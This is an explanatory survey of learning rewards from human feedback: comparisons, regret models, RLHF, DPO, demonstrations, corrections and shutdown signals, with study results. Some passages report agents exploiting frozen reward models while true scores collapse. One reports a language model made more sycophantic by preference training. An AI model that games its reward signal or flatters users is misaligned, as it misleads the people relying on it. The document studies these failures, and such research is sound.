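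An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps. People compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which contain at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.6% of the total. The reward model supplied the reward for the rest. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, put the share that a person has to review lower, at around 0.1%.

The reward model generalises from the existing labels but adds no information about what the evaluator wants. If people prefer clips in which Hopper moves right, the model can reward movement to the right in situations nobody has judged. It can also generalise wrongly, and the policy then trains on incorrect rewards.

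By 2017, learning a reward model from comparisons had brought the cost of labels close to the cost of computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of training on one Atari game cost about $25 in rented hardware, while 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

### What the summed reward leaves out

Two clips usually start in different situations, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose a robot gets −1 for every step until it reaches its charging dock. In one clip it takes two steps towards the dock, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, but most people would prefer the first.

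*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available. Regret uses the advantage from the previous section, but measures it against the best possible policy rather than the agent's current one. Each step away from the dock adds 2 to the regret, one for the wasted step and one for the step back, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first a regret of 0. With regret in place of summed reward, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being chosen. In tests with human comparisons, regret described people's choices better than summed reward did.

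Most systems still assume that people judge behaviours by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that if people judge by regret instead, the number that the reward model learns for each step is closer to an advantage than to a reward. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) objects that evaluators often don't know the best policy and so can't judge regret. It assumes that people estimate how well the agent they are watching will do next.

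Christiano and colleagues may have reduced the problem by telling contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. The summed-reward formula assumes that people judge clips in roughly this way.

### Results on robots, games and a backflip

Most of the test tasks already had a score. The researchers hid it from the agent during training and used it afterwards to measure success. They also ran the method with a simulated evaluator that always chose the clip with the higher score.

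On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which would have helped the agent reach that reward.

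The seven Atari games were harder. People supplied 5,500 labels per game, and the results varied:

| Games | Compared with training on the game's score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, with only 3,300 simulated labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close with simulated labels, but slower to learn; with human labels, the Qbert agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Clear improvement during training, but never equal |
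| Enduro | Better with human labels; simulated labels had difficulty |

Leike and colleagues are harsher about two of these games and say that the system failed to work at all on Qbert and Breakout.

The method is most useful where no score exists. The researchers used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper, a simulated robot, to do backflips and land upright each time. This took less than an hour, and according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave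 this feedback themselves, so these examples don't show how well untrained evaluators would have done.

### People against the simulated evaluator

Human labels were usually somewhat less useful than simulated ones. On the robotics tasks they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient. On Atari, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues list several possible causes. People made mistakes, and different contractors working on the same run judged differently. Contractors also labelled at an uneven pace, so their labels were concentrated in a few stages of training. In Qbert, short clips can be confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

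People did better than the simulated evaluator in two cases. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. In Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one.

Such help can also backfire. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used the same kind of comparisons on nine games, after training the agents to imitate expert players. Agents trained on contractors' comparisons did better than those trained on the simulated evaluator's only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This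 led to what the researchers call "reward pits" in the reward model, where the agent could keep earning reward by repeating the same useless movement. Live praise can cause similar reward cycles.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also penalized the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do. The apparent errors in their labels, when measured against the score, therefore partly reflect a different goal.

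### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, using simulated labels, to see what difference it made.

**Clips or single frames.** On the robotics tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing the same number of clips. Longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they took rose linearly with clip length, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this happened. Assmus and colleagues found a similar trade-off in theory and simulation. With very short clips, the evaluator has to guess what will happen next, while longer clips leave time for fewer comparisons. The best length increased with the amount of behaviour the evaluator could view.

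**Comparisons or scores.** In another version, the simulated evaluator gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Although an exact number contains more information than a choice, comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards there varied widely in size and were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither version was consistently better. Human evaluators would probably do worse with scores than this test suggests, because the researchers found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them.

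The full method trains three reward models on different random samples of the labels and averages their predictions. It also considers ten times as many pairs as it needs and asks about the ones on which the three models disagree most. On some tasks, selecting pairs by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from it and went back to random pairs.

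When all the labels came from the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. As the policy improved, it reached situations that those clips did not cover, and the reward model overestimated the reward there. When labelling continues throughout training, an evaluator can see the new behaviour and rate it lower.

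Collecting a large set of labels does not remove this risk if labelling then stops. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes in the reward models, and their predicted reward went up while their game scores collapsed. The researchers saw lasting failures of this kind only with frozen reward models.

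### Marking progress within one episode

Episodes are difficult to compare when no two are alike. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a simulated playhouse, where a person might ask it to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. Two five-minute sessions could have different rooms, conversations and tasks, so choosing the better one would mean little. Instead, people watched a recording of one session and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong.

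This looks like the praise and criticism of the previous section, but the algorithm interprets each mark as a comparison. A positive mark means that the person prefers the situation after it to the situation before it. The reward model estimates a utility U for the session up to each moment, and the Bradley-Terry formula then compares two moments in the same session:

P(later preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(U_earlier − U_later))

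The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility U, so the rewards over a session add up to the final U minus the initial U. Suppose U rises by 2 when the agent picks up the tissue roll and falls by 2 when the agent drops it. Picking up and dropping the roll ten times then gives a total reward of zero, whereas an algorithm that counted only the praise would reward every pick-up.

The researchers collected 5.1 million marks, about 14 per session. They first trained the agent to imitate people and then continued with reinforcement learning on the learned reward. In live tests it succeeded in 89% of sessions, which was 93% of the human success rate and significantly better than imitation alone. It improved more at moving objects than at answering questions. One reason may be that training replayed recordings of the person's side of the session, so nobody could respond to what the agent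 said.

Abramson and colleagues warn that the marks may favour short-term progress. An agent might avoid taking apart a badly built tower, even if that is the only way to finish the job, because dismantling a tower usually earns a negative mark.

### Whole replies from language models

Language models make comparison easier because researchers can give a model the same prompt twice and get two complete replies. The evaluator then compares whole behaviours that start from the same point, for which summed reward and regret lead to the same predictions, so the difficulty with clips does not arise.

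In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to continuing stories in a given style and summarising text. They showed people four replies at a time, so that one reading of the prompt was enough for all four, and extended the Bradley-Terry formula to four options. They built the reward model from the language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number for the whole reply.

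They also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_ref. For a prompt x and a reply y, the policy π gets the reward

r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

If β is 0.1 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the original model to give a particular reply, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.3. The penalty keeps the text coherent and the policy's replies close to the kind on which the reward model was trained.

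As in Pong, fresh labels helped with the harder of these tasks. When comparing summaries of online posts, people preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time over one trained only on labels for the original model's output. Fresh labels made no difference on the style tasks.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned this into a three-step procedure:

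1. People write good replies to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's replies to each prompt, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy, trains the language model to score well with the reward model.

Evaluators preferred the replies of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The second and third steps can alternate, but most of the comparisons came from models that had completed only the first step.

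### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, replaces the last two steps with one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about the penalised reward above. For any reward r, the policy that maximises it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy thus multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible reply, which is impractical. Solving the equation for the reward gives

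r(x, y) = β × ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels out. The policy's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the reward model in the loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × ln[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β × ln[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one. The difference is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the chosen reply is 53%. The loss is still high, so training pushes the two probabilities further apart.

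DPO needs only a fixed set of labelled pairs, and the model doesn't write replies during training. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue.

However, DPO in this form also loses the stand-in for the evaluator. Nothing judges the new replies that the policy would give as it changes. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much this matters for a model with 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model ranked the replies in every version of DPO, and the versions differed in how recent the replies were. Another language model then judged the results on a benchmark called AlpacaEval:

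| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 27.3% |
| DPO, all replies written before training | 53.2% |
| DPO, replies from a copy updated every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| DPO, replies from the current model at every step | 83.1% |
| GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with current replies | 75.2% |

What mattered most was whether the feedback concerned the model's current behaviour. The choice between DPO and reinforcement learning made less difference.

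Whether RLHF or DPO works better may also depend on which network is more limited. In experiments in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), RLHF did better when the reward model was good but the policy network was too limited to represent the best policy, while DPO did better when the reward model was too simple. With few labels, a separate reward model learned people's preferences more accurately than DPO did. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DPO as simpler and often strong, but says that carefully tuned RLHF with newly generated replies can beat it on harder problems.

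DPO is a poor fit for the robots and games where this method began. Z cancels only if both behaviours start from the same situation, and the derivation also assumes that chance plays no part in what happens after each action. Assmus and colleagues designed SP3O to learn from clips without these restrictions and without a reward model, but it needs a huge number of answers. In their simulated robot tests, each pair received 50 simulated answers. For runs of 1,000 steps cut into 50-step clips, that comes to about 4.5 million answers per training run, compared with the 700 labels that Christiano and colleagues used.

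Developers of language models often avoid the cost of human labels by having other models produce the comparisons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers of the language model OLMo 3 made 125,000 of its DPO pairs by always treating a large model's reply as better than a much smaller model's. After the DPO stage, which also used other pairs, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 was more than twice as likely as before to agree with users sycophantically.

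## Demonstrations, corrections and switching the agent off

An evaluator who compares two clips can only choose between things the agent has already done. If both are bad, the choice does not show what a good attempt would look like. Someone standing next to a robot has more options. They can demonstrate the whole task by steering the robot through it, push it onto a better path while it moves, take over the controls for a few seconds, or switch it off.

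*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that a robot can interpret most of these signals with the same formula, even though they seem to have little in common.

### Feedback as a choice between options

Jeon and colleagues treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour of the robot. For example, someone watching a robot near its off switch can press the switch or leave it alone. Pressing it stands for the path so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the path the robot was about to take. A person who presses the switch therefore seems to prefer that the robot stand still rather than finish that path.

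Write C for the set of options, c for the chosen one, ψ(c) for the behaviour it stands for and r for the person's reward function. The chance that the person chooses c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Better options are exponentially more likely. The number β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to choose the best option. With two clips as the options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

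The formula gives the chance of a signal if the goal is known, but the robot has to infer the goal from the signal. It starts with a probability for each possible reward function, multiplies each by the chance that someone with that goal would have made this choice, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It can combine several signals by multiplying by one such chance for each signal, provided the person's errors are independent.

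The same reasoning covers signals that nobody meant to send. If a carpet lies on the shortest route through a house and looks untouched, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. Even a hand-written reward function is a choice from those the engineer could have written. It shows what worked in the situations the engineer had in mind, and may be wrong elsewhere.

### Four signals about a rug

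Jeon and colleagues illustrate the formula with a robot that has to cross a grid with a rug in it. The robot does not know whether its owner likes or dislikes three things: the robot going on the rug, the rug getting dirty, and the robot reaching a goal square. That makes eight combinations. In a simplified version, the robot can take four paths:

| Path | Goes on the rug | Dirties the rug | Reaches the goal |
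|---|---|---|---|
| Around | No | No | Yes |
| Across | Yes | No | Yes |
| Along the edge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stop short | No | No | No |

If the owner never makes mistakes, the chosen option must be at least as good as the others, which rules out some of the combinations:

| Signal | Options | What the robot learns | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: the owner prefers "around" to "across" | Around, across | Going on the rug is bad | 4 |
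| Demonstration: the owner steers the robot around | All four paths | The rug and dirt are bad, the goal is good | 1 |
| Correction: the robot heads across and the owner pushes it around | The three paths that reach the goal | The rug and dirt are bad | 2 |
| Shutdown: the owner stops the robot before it crosses | Stop short, across | Crossing to the goal is worse than stopping | 6 |

The comparison gives the robot no information about the goal because both paths reach it. The correction has the same limitation. A push moves the robot at only one point, so the robot needs a rule for the rest of the path. In the method Jeon and colleagues describe, the robot bends the path smoothly through the new point and keeps both ends fixed. Every possible push then leads to the goal, so the robot cannot learn from the owner's choice of push whether the goal is good.

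The shutdown leaves the most combinations open, because it rules out only that the owner is happy with both the route over the rug and the goal. But it can add to the demonstration, which shows that the goal is good and the rug is bad without showing which matters more. A robot that has received both signals can infer that crossing the rug is worse than never reaching the goal, so it should stop if a chair later blocks the way around.

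Real owners make mistakes. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1, dirtying the rug costs 1 and going on it costs 2. The paths are then worth 1 (around), −1 (across), 0 (along the edge) and 0 (stop short). The chance that the owner gives the signal described above depends on β:

| β | Comparison | Demonstration | Correction | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 53% | 67% | 73% |
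| 3 | 99.8% | 91% | 95% | 95% |

### Demonstrations early, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that could ask for either a demonstration or a comparison, and always chose the one that should rule out the most reward functions. It learned how much a simulated person valued each of three colours in a grid. The researchers repeated this for 50 sets of values, with ten questions each, and tested what the robot had learned on new grids.

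Demonstrations ruled out many possible reward functions at first but few after that. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually ruled out more. The robot that could use both did better on the new grids than one limited to demonstrations, and it needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons. Later demonstrations probably added little because similar reward functions often have the same best path. Comparing two paths that those functions rank differently can still separate them.

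The results support the order that Ibarz and colleagues used for Atari games, where agents imitated expert players before people compared clips. Jeon and colleagues also gave the example of a robot arm that has to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A hand-written reward function worked in two settings but left many other reward functions possible, some of which gave bad paths in two new settings. After one improved path and one comparison, all the remaining reward functions gave the right path in all four settings.

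In the simulation, however, the robot treated every answer as free of mistakes, which favours demonstrations.

### How reliable the person is

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, calculated how much a robot could expect to learn from each type of signal at different values of β, the person's level of rationality. Demonstrations were the most informative when the person was highly rational. When the person made many mistakes, comparisons were more informative, even when β was the same for both types of signal.

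The rug example suggests why. At β = 1, the owner picks the better of two paths 88% of the time but demonstrates the best of four only 53% of the time. Real tasks have far more than four possible paths, and many of them reveal little about the goal. A careless demonstrator may well produce one of these, but a robot that asks for a comparison can leave them out.

The robot also has to assume a value for β, and many systems use 1. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does much more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the owner of the rug demonstrates the path along the edge by mistake. If the robot assumes β = 1, it calculates that someone with the owner's true goal would do this 20% of the time. At β = 3 the figure is 4.5%, and at β = 10 it is about 1 in 22,000. A goal that favours dirt explains the demonstration much better, so the robot becomes confident that the owner likes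 a dirty rug.

Assuming too low a value of β is safer. If the person makes no mistakes, the true goal remains among the best explanations at any β, although too low a β leaves the robot less sure of that goal than it could be.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by asking people to pursue a goal the robot already knew and measuring how well they did. In simulations, this helped with people who made random mistakes or were short-sighted, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because no value of β describes that habit well.

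They also tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. The researchers gave the controls slippery dynamics to make demonstrating hard. Using an estimated β instead of 1 improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. The estimate helped most when the robot could choose which type of signal to request. The experiment shows that β can matter, but it had too few people and too awkward an interface to show which values are typical. It also did not account for demonstrations taking longer than comparisons.

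### When the robot has the wrong options in mind

A comparison shows the person both options, but with the other signals the robot has to guess what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can make the robot learn the wrong goal.

Suppose the rug's owner thinks a chair is blocking the way around. They dislike the robot going on the rug but want it to reach the goal, so they demonstrate the path across. The robot can see that the way around is clear, so it concludes that they like having it on the rug. Similarly, an owner who switches the robot off at bedtime has given no opinion about its path, but a robot that considers only the two options above will infer one.

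*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices. Displaying the options does not fully solve this problem, because a person comparing two clips can also miss something in one of them.

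Freedman and colleagues measured the harm done when a robot is wrong about which options a person could choose from, using simulated people who demonstrated paths through grids containing lava. The mistake typically did not change how well the robot behaved. The robot tended to become overconfident if the set of options it assumed was too small, and underconfident if the set was too large. The researchers also proved that the gains and losses cancel on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse.

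The harm was greatest when the robot's model wrongly included the best path among the person's options and left out other options they did have. The losses could then be ten times as large as in milder cases. At worst, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one available and learns the opposite of their goal.

One such mismatch came from a misunderstanding of the word "goal". The simulated person took it to mean the end of the task and so considered only paths that ended at the goal square. The best path avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot treated the demonstration as if the person had considered the better path and rejected it.

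A robot can detect that it was wrong about a person's options if the person does something outside the set it assumed. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on a safe policy.

### Six types of feedback under the same conditions

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with cars on roads. They simulated all the feedback, using each environment's true reward and agents that had already mastered the task:

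| Type | What the simulated evaluator provided |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip |
| Comparison | The better of two clips |
| Demonstration | A clip of expert behaviour, which the reward model learned to prefer to random behaviour |
| Correction | A better clip from the same starting point |
| Description | A score for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

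For each type of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or on 10,000 groups, and then used it to train new agents. They repeated this with five sets of feedback.

Other types of feedback often matched or beat comparisons. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. In three environments, some types produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as the four-legged Ant, every type produced agents that performed well below those trained on the true reward. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions.

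A more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a better agent. For Ant, the learned rewards followed the true reward closely, but the agents performed poorly. For a simulated humanoid, the learned rewards followed the true reward much less closely, but the agents performed near expert level.

Combining the feedback types gave mixed results. When Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of all six reward models, the combination matched the best single type for a running robot called HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average single type for a two-legged walker. This result is weaker than Jeon and colleagues' result on grids, where the robot could choose the most useful question at each point.

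The strong results for descriptions probably overstate what people could achieve. The simulated evaluator computed the average true reward of each group, and a person would find it difficult to give 10,000 accurate scores for groups of joint angles and motor commands. Giving each feedback type the same number of items also ignores the time involved, since a person can rate a clip much faster than they can demonstrate a better one.

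### Robots that people correct during training

In many recent robot systems, the robot does not infer its goal from corrections. A separate signal indicates whether it succeeded, and the corrections help it find out how. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach in a system called HIL-SERL to train robot arms in tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf:

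1. A person steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A network learns to tell them apart, and its verdict becomes the reward.
2. The person usually gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises while the person watches, and the person can take over at any time with a 3D mouse.
4. The learning algorithm draws half of its training examples from demonstrations and corrections, and half from everything that happened during practice.

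The robots succeeded in every test, with 100 trials for each separate skill. Most skills took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt took six. The twelve skills together took just under 24 hours, including pauses and computing time. The person held the controls for only part of the training, and takeovers fell to zero by the end in the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plotted them.

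Robots that learned by imitation succeeded only 49.7% of the time on average, and were slower when they did succeed. For most tasks they had received as many demonstrations and corrections as the HIL-SERL robots. The advantage came largely from practice with a reward, which allowed the robots to improve on what people had shown them. But practice was not enough without corrections:

| Training | Memory card inserted | Dashboard part fitted |
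|---|---|---|
| Practice without human help | 0% | 0% |
| Practice with 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% |
| Imitation with demonstrations and corrections | 29% | 41% |
| Practice with demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% |

Corrections show the robot what to do in situations it reached through its own mistakes, and good demonstrators rarely get into those situations. When the task was flipping an object in a pan, where it would be difficult for a person to take over, the robot reached a 100% success rate by practicing with demonstrations and without corrections.

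Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, applied a similar idea at the company Physical Intelligence to a much larger model, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The system uses these predictions to mark each action as good or bad, but it always marks a person's actions during a correction as good. The model trains on all the actions, with the mark as part of its input, and the robot then runs with the mark set to "good".

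With this training, the robots succeeded more than 90% of the time at folding T-shirts and shorts, making espresso and assembling boxes. On espresso and a harder laundry task, they completed more than twice as many attempts per hour as they did after learning from demonstrations, and failed about half as often.

Box assembly took two rounds of practice, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which an expert stepped in. If each of those 360 attempts lasted the full ten minutes allowed, one round would take 60 hours of an expert's attention, far more than Luo and colleagues needed for any skill they taught.

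A robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up 97% of the time without any corrections, after two rounds of 600 attempts in which only success or failure was recorded. Amin and colleagues see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot approaches it would not find alone. They do not expect corrections to make the robot faster, because a person taking over disrupts the task and even experts correct inconsistently.

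### What a takeover reveals

A takeover signals both that the person disliked how things were going and that they preferred to do something else. Some algorithms use only the first signal. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one called RLIF, which gives the robot a negative reward when a takeover begins and does not assume that the person's own actions are good.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to supervise simulated robots in three tasks to study how people take over. The participants stepped in when the robot had not made progress for some time, whereas earlier simulations had assumed that people step in when the robot takes a bad action. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. A negative reward for the last action alone would therefore often punish the wrong behavior, as a late key press can.

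*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) gives further evidence that the useful information lies before the takeover. It compared two networks that had to recognise when a robot needed help. The network trained on moments during human corrections did not respond in any of ten test runs. The network trained on the moments just before corrections responded in all ten, although on one task it caught only 17 of 36 takeovers in separate data.

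Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people's corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations, and that the fully trained robot usually had a better action available. Sometimes the person and the robot were simply solving the task in different ways, such as by gripping an object from opposite sides. Always counting corrections as good, as Amin and colleagues do, is therefore safer with experts than with ordinary users.

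A person's correction can also teach the robot to value the mistake being corrected. If the robot jams a plug against a socket and a person takes over and inserts the plug, the reward for success makes the jam look like a step towards success. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly giving long corrections that finish the task, because they make the robot overestimate the value of the situations that came before. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for actions like the person's, but stop that bonus from spreading back to the steps that led to the takeover. In their tests, success rates were 10–50% higher than with competing methods.

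Earlier intervention avoids some of this trouble. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compared robots trained on corrections made after a mistake with robots trained on corrections made just before one. In 120 successful attempts each, the robots trained on late corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, and those trained on early corrections made 21. The late corrections had taught the first group to recover even when nothing had gone wrong.

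## How many bits a human judgement carries

An evaluator who chooses one of N possible answers conveys at most log₂ N bits of information. The answer carries that much only if all N answers are equally likely beforehand and the evaluator never makes a mistake.

| Judgement | Possible answers | Most it can carry (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 2 | 1 |
| Left, right or tie | 3 | 1.58 |
| Best of four replies | 4 | 2 |
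| Preference on a five-point scale | 5 | 2.32 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 |
| Ranking of four replies | 24 | 4.58 |
| Ranking of nine replies | 362,880 | 18.5 |

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, and Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) give this limit as a reason to let people comment in words (*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*).

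### A backflip from 180 bytes

The simulated robot Hopper learned its backflip from 900 comparisons. Even with ties allowed, these carried at most 900 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1,426 bits, or 178 bytes, which is about the size of a thirty-word sentence in a plain text file. That seems far too little to specify the finished policy, which has to choose forces for every joint, many times a second, from whatever position the robot is in.

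Most of what the agent learned came from practice. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an agent has to learn about its environment. They considered a world with n states and m actions in each, where the agent initially knows nothing about what the actions do. There are mⁿ possible policies. They proved that, for any goal that favours some states over others, each policy is equally likely to be the best.

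With 100 states and 4 actions, identifying the best policy takes 100 × log₂ 4 = 200 bits. All 200 bits are about how the world works, so an agent that knew its goal perfectly would still have to learn them all. Hopper's actions are continuous, so the formula doesn't apply to it, but its learning divides up in a similar way. The comparisons conveyed the goal, and about 70 hours of simulated experience supplied the rest of what it needed to learn.

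The design of the reward model also helped, because a neural network applies what it learns from one labelled movement to similar ones.

### Rankings and scores

A ranking of nine replies gives a reward model 36 pairwise comparisons to train on. But the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate comparisons could carry, because some of the comparisons follow from others. If an evaluator ranks A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information.

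Mistakes in a ranking are also linked. If the evaluator misreads the best of nine replies and ranks it last, eight of the 36 pairwise comparisons are wrong. A training method that treats the comparisons as independent will give that ranking too much weight.

In theory a score can carry many bits, but people use the same scale in different ways. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people scored the output of eight systems on 290 items from a benchmark for emotional writing. Their average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The correlations between their scores were about 0.17, which the researchers had first reported as low but positive agreement. Correlation ignores whether one person scores everything higher than another. Krippendorff's alpha, which takes this into account and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.014.

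Subtracting each person's average would remove only part of this problem, because the three also disagreed about which systems were better. Once the researchers accounted for this disagreement, the differences between the systems were no longer statistically significant.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators judging aesthetic quality agreed more when they compared items than when they scored them from 1 to 5. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, and another did so in 81%. Someone who uses the extremes 81% of the time can convey at most 1.8 bits per score, even without making mistakes, because their scores are easier to guess.

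Comparisons had a milder version of the same problem. Some annotators never declared a tie, while one did so about a quarter of the time, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

### Pass or fail

Some judgements record only whether an attempt succeeded. If the agent succeeds half the time, each result carries 1 bit. If it succeeds 1% of the time, a failure is what everyone expected and gives only −log₂ 0.99 = 0.014 bits. A success gives 6.6 bits, but only one attempt in a hundred produces one. The average is

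0.99 × 0.014 + 0.01 × 6.6 ≈ 0.08 bits

An agent that succeeds either 1% or 99% of the time needs about 12 attempts to receive one bit from pass-or-fail signals, so these signals work best on tasks of medium difficulty.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this kind of counting to language models that learn mathematics from right-or-wrong results. One training run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the results carried at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. If every problem had a success rate of 1%, the figure would fall to about 26,000 bits.

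The researchers reasoned that so little information should fit into few adjustable parameters. They froze a model with 8 billion parameters and trained only an add-on with 3 million. This worked as well as training the whole model. The result is consistent with the estimate but doesn't confirm it, since the add-on could hold far more than 320,000 bits.

Language models often improve a great deal within a few hundred steps of training on one result per attempt, even though this gives them far less information than predicting every word of ordinary text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests two reasons. The few bits in each result concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in text are irrelevant to it. The model has also already learned so much from text that it needs only a small change. An agent that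 starts from nothing lacks this prior learning, which fits the enormous amount of practice that game-playing agents have needed.

### From agreement to accuracy

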